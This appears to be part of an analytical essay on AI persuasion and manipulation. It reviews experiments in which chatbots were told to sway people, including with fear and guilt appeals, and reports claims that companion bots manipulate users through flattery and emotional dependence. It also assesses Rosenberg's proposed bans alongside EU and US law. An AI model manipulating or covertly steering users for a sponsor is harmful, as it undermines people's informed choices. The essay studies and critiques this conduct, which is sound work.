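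Another version was explicitly told to use tactics such as appeals to fear and guilt. In the policy conversations, such tactics appeared in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the version given only the goal, but the two were about equally persuasive. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, while attempts to malign other groups were associated with more.

This fits poorly with the idea that an agent persuades by exploiting people's emotions. Rosenberg could reply that a skilled agent would do so only with people who respond to it, and Akbulut and colleagues did not test an agent that could identify them.

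### Does personal data help?

In politics, personalisation has helped very little. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave models each person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions also details such as age and party. This increased persuasion by 0.43 percentage points on average, and no personalisation method added more than 1 point. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence added 2.29 points over a basic instruction to be persuasive.

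Two experiments outside politics gave opposite results. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 US investors to rank three anonymised drug-company stocks, discuss them with an AI, and rank them again. The AI defended a ranking the researchers had assigned it in advance. When it tied its arguments to facts about the investor's life, such as their job, income or household, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% when it did not. The odds of moving further towards the AI's ranking roughly doubled.

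Matching the AI's style to the investor's personality had no reliable effect. The unpersonalised AI also knew each person's first ranking and the reasons for it, so the gain came from adding details about their life and values. But neither kind of personalisation detectably changed how likely people said they were to invest.

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, found that personalisation could make an AI assistant less persuasive. Their 407 UK participants considered a flood-protection budget that experts had recommended for a fictional city. An assistant then argued against the experts, using the same prewritten points for everyone. The plain, neutral version reduced confidence in the experts the most. Explaining the points in terms of a participant's job or hobbies made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive on a 0–100 scale, and so did adding praise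 and emojis. An assistant that did both was about as persuasive as the plain version.

One possible explanation is that personal facts help when they are relevant to the decision. Income and age affect how much financial risk makes sense for someone, but a hobby is irrelevant to a flood budget. The assistant also announced that it was using the person's background, which may have made the tailoring seem clumsy. If relevance explains the results, a personal profile would be more useful to a seller of investments than to a political campaign. However, two experiments are weak evidence for this.

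In both cases the AI had little freedom to change tactics. Rahman and colleagues' agent followed the same six-stage argument with everyone. Yazan and colleagues' assistant did not know what the participant had decided, yet 54% to 60% of those who had approved the budget then rejected it. Neither experiment included a group that heard no AI, so some people might have changed their minds just from considering the question again. Still, a largely scripted agent seems able to shift people's views substantially.

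### Does sensing reactions add more?

The chatbots in these experiments already respond to what people type, so the results do not rule out a benefit from adaptation. Most of the experiments lack a comparison with an equally informative chatbot that cannot react.

The method closest to Rosenberg's controller comes from the 2025 political experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's belief, given the dialogue so far. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted shift. This increased persuasion by 2.32 percentage points for open-source models, but only about 0.63 points for commercial models such as GPT-4.5. It also made the open-source models state more facts, which may explain part of their gain. The system learned from other people's conversations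 and had no record of what had worked on the person it was talking to.

One small trial, *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), has gone beyond text. It put 24 people in virtual reality headsets and had GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, argue against opinions they held. Each person had four spoken conversations. In two of them, the chatbot received measures of how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during each turn, with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt.

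With sensing on, opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale than with sensing off. People moved towards it in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing on, compared with 12 of 46 with sensing off. Before they knew about the sensing, they also rated the sensing chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive. The average opinion shift of 0.57 points is large if it is real, at nearly a tenth of the scale, but its confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 1.07, or from almost nothing to almost a fifth of the scale.

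The bigger problem is that Wei and colleagues switched the signals and the instructions on and off together. In a preliminary test, judges saw emotional adaptation in nearly all replies when the model had both, but in only 15% when it had the instructions alone. The signals clearly changed what the chatbot said, but nobody checked whether it read people correctly, so invented numbers might have changed its replies just as much. The chatbot also asked fewer questions with sensing on, and a more assertive style might persuade people by itself.

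No published trial appears to have isolated how much correctly reading a listener's voice, face or body adds to persuasion. Researchers could test this by giving every participant the same chatbot with the same instructions to adapt. One group's chatbot would receive the listener's own live signals, and another's would receive signals recorded from a different person. Any difference in persuasion would come from reading the right person. The researchers would also need to cap the number of words and claims, so that neither group's chatbot could persuade more by saying more, and to test voice, face and heart rate separately.

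Such a trial would have to be large. For a standard test with 80% power, each group needs about *n* = 15.7 × σ²/δ² people, where σ is the standard deviation of opinion change and δ is the difference to detect. If we assume for illustration that σ is 20 points, the trial needs about 400 people per group to detect a gain of 4 points and about 6,300 to detect a gain of 1 point. A small gain is quite possible if, as Moore and colleagues suggest, persuasion requires little insight into the listener.

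### How long does the effect last?

Some of the effect lasts for months, but most of it fades. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In the contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 participants rate the same proposals again 5 to 10 months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, too little to distinguish from zero. When the donation participants received a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

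How reassuring it is that the effect fades depends on what the persuader wants. A sponsor who wants a sale needs the effect to last only until the customer pays, and a political campaign only until polling day. Lasting control over what someone believes would take more than one 14-minute chat. An assistant that a person wears all day could repeat its case whenever the effect began to fade. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or increase it.

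## What rules does he propose, and would they work?

Rosenberg's main proposal is to ban AI agents from using people's reactions to become more persuasive. Since 2023 he has added rules on data, disclosure and advertising, and he now thinks it would be best to outlaw conversational advertising altogether.

### How the proposals grew

In the 2023 workshop paper, Rosenberg proposed that regulators stop platforms from "closing the loop" around people for persuasive purposes. His example was a ban on tracking emotional reactions through voice, face or other biometrics. A chatbot could obey that ban and still adapt to every typed reply. In his CEPA essay three months later, he extended the ban to verbal reactions. This made the ban much broader, because an agent can't hold a conversation without using what the other person says.

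In May 2024 he turned to the business model, calling in VentureBeat for a ban or very strict limits on interactive conversational advertising, which he considers a "gateway drug" to conversational propaganda. He added two rules in an early-2025 VentureBeat essay. Agents should state their objective, such as selling a car or winning a vote, at the start, and they should have no access to personal data that could help them sway the user.

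In the book chapter, Rosenberg extends the rules to AI glasses. He wants platforms to discard data on where people go and what they do, limit their use of emotional data, and tell people when their emotions are being monitored. Virtual product placements would have to glow, shimmer or otherwise stand out from real objects. Virtual spokespeople would have to look different from real people and name their sponsor. He would also outlaw "familial mirroring", in which an avatar wins trust by subtly resembling the user's face, or by imitating the voice or mannerisms of the user or a relative. In the XR Guild entry, he suggests banning records of which persuasive tactics work on a person.

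Rosenberg says he is no fan of overly aggressive regulation and wants "smart, narrow restrictions", but his latest proposal is not narrow. In his answer to Elon University's survey, Rosenberg (2026) proposes that agents not use closed loops to talk people into anything they did not explicitly ask for help with. When people do ask, he would allow such loops only for medical, health and educational purposes, case by case, with the user's opt-in.

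The rule would forbid an assistant from talking a woman out of impulse purchases even if she had asked it to and nobody else profited, because budgeting is not medicine, health or education. Read literally, it would also stop a chatbot from persuading a suicidal user to phone a helpline, unless the user had asked for that kind of help. Rosenberg presumably intends neither result. He could avoid both by limiting the ban to agents that serve a third party's interests.

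### His forecasts and the products on sale

In the early-2025 essay, Rosenberg argued that the cheap Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had greatly reduced the cost of running persuasive agents in real time, which he saw as the last barrier to them. He predicted that by the end of the year AI agents would become a new form of targeted media that could optimise its influence on people.

For advertising, that was too early. Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalise the content and ads they see, but the chatbot did not argue for the advertised products. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT only in February 2026, in labelled boxes separate from the chatbot's answers (OpenAI, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026).

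Rosenberg's forecast looks more accurate if keeping people talking counts as an influence objective. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) argues that companies often design companion bots to manipulate users through flattery and emotional dependence. But those bots have no outside sponsor, and Rosenberg's essay was mainly about selling and misinformation.

A product close to his virtual spokesperson arrived in September 2026, more than eight months after his deadline. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let people talk to a business's agent after clicking an ad. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI tests a ChatGPT ad format where the click opens a conversation* (2026) describes an earlier version, in which the advertiser writes custom instructions for the agent and can connect it to product listings and forms that collect customers' details. An advertiser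 could therefore give the agent an influence objective, and the agent can answer a customer's doubts as they come up.

But the customer chooses to start the conversation with the sponsored agent. *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that this conversation is labeled and separate from the original chat, and that only selected US advertisers can take part. The product resembles the conversational advertising in Rosenberg's 2005 patent application more than the hidden persuaders in his recent work. There appears to be no public evidence that these agents learn which arguments work on a particular customer.

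The wider advertising business has grown quickly. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* lists 89 countries, more than 100,000 advertisers and over 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users as of October 2026. Those numbers support Rosenberg's May 2024 forecast that conversational agents would affect everyone's lives within two to three years, if "everyone" is not taken literally. He also expected assistants that watch and listen all day to be ubiquitous by 2030, a prediction that is still unresolved.

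AI glasses are on sale, but they do not yet work like the ones in his coffeehouse example. UploadVR's *Meta AI Data Will Be Used For Targeted Advertising From December* reports that Meta's change covers conversations through its smart glasses and Quest headsets, although advertisers can't see them. The targeted ads appear on services such as Facebook and Instagram. Meta's *AI GLASSES LEGAL* states that the company stores recordings and transcripts of voice interactions by default to improve its products.

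*Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Meta would also use people's activity on other companies' sites and apps to personalise its chatbot's replies. Users can switch off the personalisation but not the data collection. So Meta has much of the data that the agent Rosenberg fears would need, and a commercial reason to build one. But its assistant does not use the data to argue for a sponsor.

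### Three cases

The table applies his main rules to a chatbot with ads, an assistant built into glasses, and an agent that teaches or coaches the user.

| Rule | Chatbot with ads | Assistant in glasses | Tutor or health coach |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persuasive feedback loops | Stops sponsored agents from adapting their pitch; permits fixed ads | Stops adaptive sales talk; permits directions and reminders | Permits the loop if the user opts in |
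| Limits on emotional data | Little effect on typed chat | Large effect, since cameras and microphones are always close | May stop a tutor from noticing frustration |
| Limits on stored behaviour | Ends ad targeting by past chats | Ends long-term records of places and habits | May erase the user's progress |
| Disclosure of sponsor and aim | Mostly in place at OpenAI | Needs a spoken or visible signal | Matters if an insurer or drug company pays |
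| No conversational advertising | Ends Sponsored Agents | Ends sponsored advice | No effect unless the agent sells something |

The limit on stored behaviour may affect ChatGPT more than the ban on feedback loops does. OpenAI picks ads by the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and interactions with ads. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a language model that uses several turns of conversation to work out what a user wants, and also runs the ad auction. This creates a slow feedback loop in which the system learns which ads a person responds to, even if nobody argues with them. A ban on *real-time* loops could miss it.

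Disclosure is harder on glasses than on a screen. ChatGPT can put an ad in a separate box, but an assistant speaking into someone's ear can't. If the wearer asks for a good restaurant and one has paid to be recommended, the assistant would have to say so each time, or perhaps read sponsored suggestions in a different voice.

Banning stored records would also restrict AI tutors. A maths tutor that records which explanations worked for a pupil holds almost the same data as a sales agent that records which pitches worked for a customer. Rosenberg's exceptions for health and education would allow the tutor's feedback loop, but his storage rules have no similar exceptions.

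### What EU law already covers

In 2023, Rosenberg complained that the EU's AI Act never directly mentioned conversational AI. That was a little unfair even then, because the European Commission's 2021 draft banned some harmful subliminal techniques and required most chatbots to tell people they were dealing with an AI.

The final text of the EU AI Act goes further. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It covers effects as well as aims, so a company can break the law without intending to manipulate anyone. Article 5 also bans systems that exploit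 people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, if they meet a similar test of significant harm.

The harm requirement is the biggest difference from Rosenberg's proposal. Article 5 almost certainly wouldn't cover an agent that persuades someone to buy a slightly overpriced toaster, which his loop ban would prohibit. Recital 29, which explains the Article 5 ban, also exempts "common and legitimate commercial practices" such as lawful advertising. The Star's *AI chatbots want you hooked* (2025), an opinion piece, argues that the Act bans clearly harmful manipulation but fails to address the addictiveness of companion chatbots.

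The Act is stricter than Rosenberg on emotion recognition in some settings and looser in others. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that infers emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A school's tutoring agent therefore can't read frustration in a pupil's face, even though Rosenberg makes an exception for education. The same technology is generally legal in a shop or a pair of glasses, but since 2 August 2026 Article 50 has required whoever deploys it to inform the people exposed to it. The Act also classes emotion recognition as high-risk, which brings heavier duties. These were due to start on the same date, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027.

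These rules apply only to emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face or voice. They don't cover an agent that detects annoyance from typed words, although words are probably its best evidence.

Article 50 also requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI, unless that is obvious, but it does not require them to reveal their objective. Older EU consumer law partly covers this, because hiding the commercial intent of a sales pitch can count as a misleading omission. Rosenberg's 2023 complaint is therefore about half right today. The Act clearly covers chatbots, but it has no rule against a chatbot that adapts its arguments to sell something, as long as it discloses that it is an AI and causes no serious harm.

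### US law

At the federal level, the US relies mainly on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. The consumer group Public Citizen quotes Rosenberg on conversational manipulation in its report *Chatbots Are Not People*. The report also cites an FTC attorney's warning that companies might exploit the "unearned human trust" people place in chatbots. The attorney noted that many serious concerns lie outside the agency's authority. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta and OpenAI, to provide information about their companion chatbots, with a focus on children.

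Some states have more specific rules. Since 2019, California has banned bots that mislead people about being artificial in order to sell something or influence a vote. The law does not limit persuasion by bots that disclose they are artificial. California's newer law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires similar disclosures and a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York adopted comparable rules in 2025.

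Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots comes closest to Rosenberg's proposals. A chatbot that advertises a product in conversation must identify the ad and disclose the sponsor. The company generally may not use what the user types to decide whether to show an ad, which product to advertise or how to present it. The law covers only one kind of chatbot, but it suggests that lawmakers can write a narrow rule without defining manipulation.

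### Objections to a ban

Few critics have addressed Rosenberg's rules by name, but any ban of this kind faces several objections. One is that every dialogue is a feedback loop, so a ban on loops would ban conversation. Rosenberg's answer is to ban only loops that serve persuasive purposes, and his 2026 version adds a test of whether the user asked for the help. The test works for a coach hired to help someone stop smoking, but less well for an assistant that helps a user choose a car while a carmaker pays for favourable treatment, because the user requested part of the influence. A regulator could ask who pays and what behaviour the system's instructions or training encourage, which is easier than judging each sentence.

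Regulators could enforce that test without access to millions of private conversations. They could inspect contracts, instructions and training goals, send in test customers with scripted objections, and compare a sponsored agent with an unsponsored one. This would also help with systems that learned to manipulate without being told to, though inspectors might miss tactics that an agent uses only on people with certain profiles or after months of contact.

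Free speech is a bigger obstacle in the United States. Courts generally uphold limits on truthful, lawful advertising only if they directly serve a substantial public interest and go no further than necessary. Political persuasion has even stronger protection. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted drug companies' use of doctors' prescribing records for marketing. Rosenberg's rule against using personal data to sway people looks vulnerable to the same challenge.

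His best reply is that the government could regulate the surveillance, such as reading a customer's pulse during a sales pitch, without regulating the message. *Sorrell* makes that argument harder, but it concerned records about doctors' work, not live readings of anyone's body. Courts have also not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that it did, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death. Disclosure rules are legally safer, since courts more readily accept requirements to state plain facts in advertising.

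Disclosure may be the least effective of his rules. In the book-choosing experiment by Salvi and colleagues, explicit "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce the chatbot's persuasion. In the earlier book experiment, steering worked even on people who guessed its direction. Rosenberg wants more than a label beside a product, and an agent that opened with "I am here to sell you this book" might put more people on their guard. Disclosure also gives people a chance to leave and gives regulators something to check, but current evidence suggests it would not cancel out the persuasion.

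Some policy experts would still require only disclosure. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the US technology think tank ITIF, recommends mandatory disclosure of paid content but opposes a ban on targeted advertising. It also advises against relying on warning labels to teach users about harms. The paper is about children's safety in general rather than Rosenberg's proposals.

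The persuasion experiments reveal another weakness in the loop ban. If AI persuades people mainly by supplying a lot of information quickly, an agent could ignore the user's face, forget every earlier conversation and still be very persuasive. The ban would then remove the part of the system with the least evidence that it persuades people. A ban on conversational advertising avoids this problem because it targets the sponsor's objective and applies however the persuasion works. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, most of the effect came from instructing the chatbot to persuade. That makes the advertising ban Rosenberg's best-supported rule. However, it would do nothing about political persuasion and would eliminate sales agents that customers find useful.

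### Keeping human weaknesses out of training data

The law professor Martin Skladany would intervene earlier, before the model learns how to manipulate. In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us* (2025), he proposes "datarails", legal limits on what developers may include in training data. He would exclude neuroscience and behavioural economics, including research on loss aversion, herd behaviour, anchoring and how the framing of a choice affects decisions. He argues that developers can't anticipate every harmful output, but they can review a dataset before they use it.

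Skladany expects AI companies to object that models can't unlearn what they know. He replies that retraining is expensive but possible. He concedes that a model might work out human weaknesses from ordinary writing, but thinks this is no reason to give it the research. Like Rosenberg, Skladany would allow exceptions for medicine and education, with those systems kept apart from other AI.

The concession is more damaging than he admits. Novels, advertisements, sales scripts and online arguments are full of persuasion, and a model can reproduce a guilt trip without being trained on papers about guilt. Datarails would also leave the model's store of facts intact, so they share the loop ban's main weakness. They would remove useful information too, since a chatbot with no information about anchoring can't warn a customer that a shop's "original price" is meant to make the discount look generous.

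Skladany's ideas on enforcement are more promising. He suggests that governments require documentation from developers, inspect random samples of training data, try to make models reveal forbidden knowledge, and pay outside hackers who succeed. Regulators could adapt the payments to Rosenberg's rules by paying researchers to catch a supposedly neutral assistant promoting a sponsor. Such promotion would be easier to prove than whether a model's training data had covered loss aversion.
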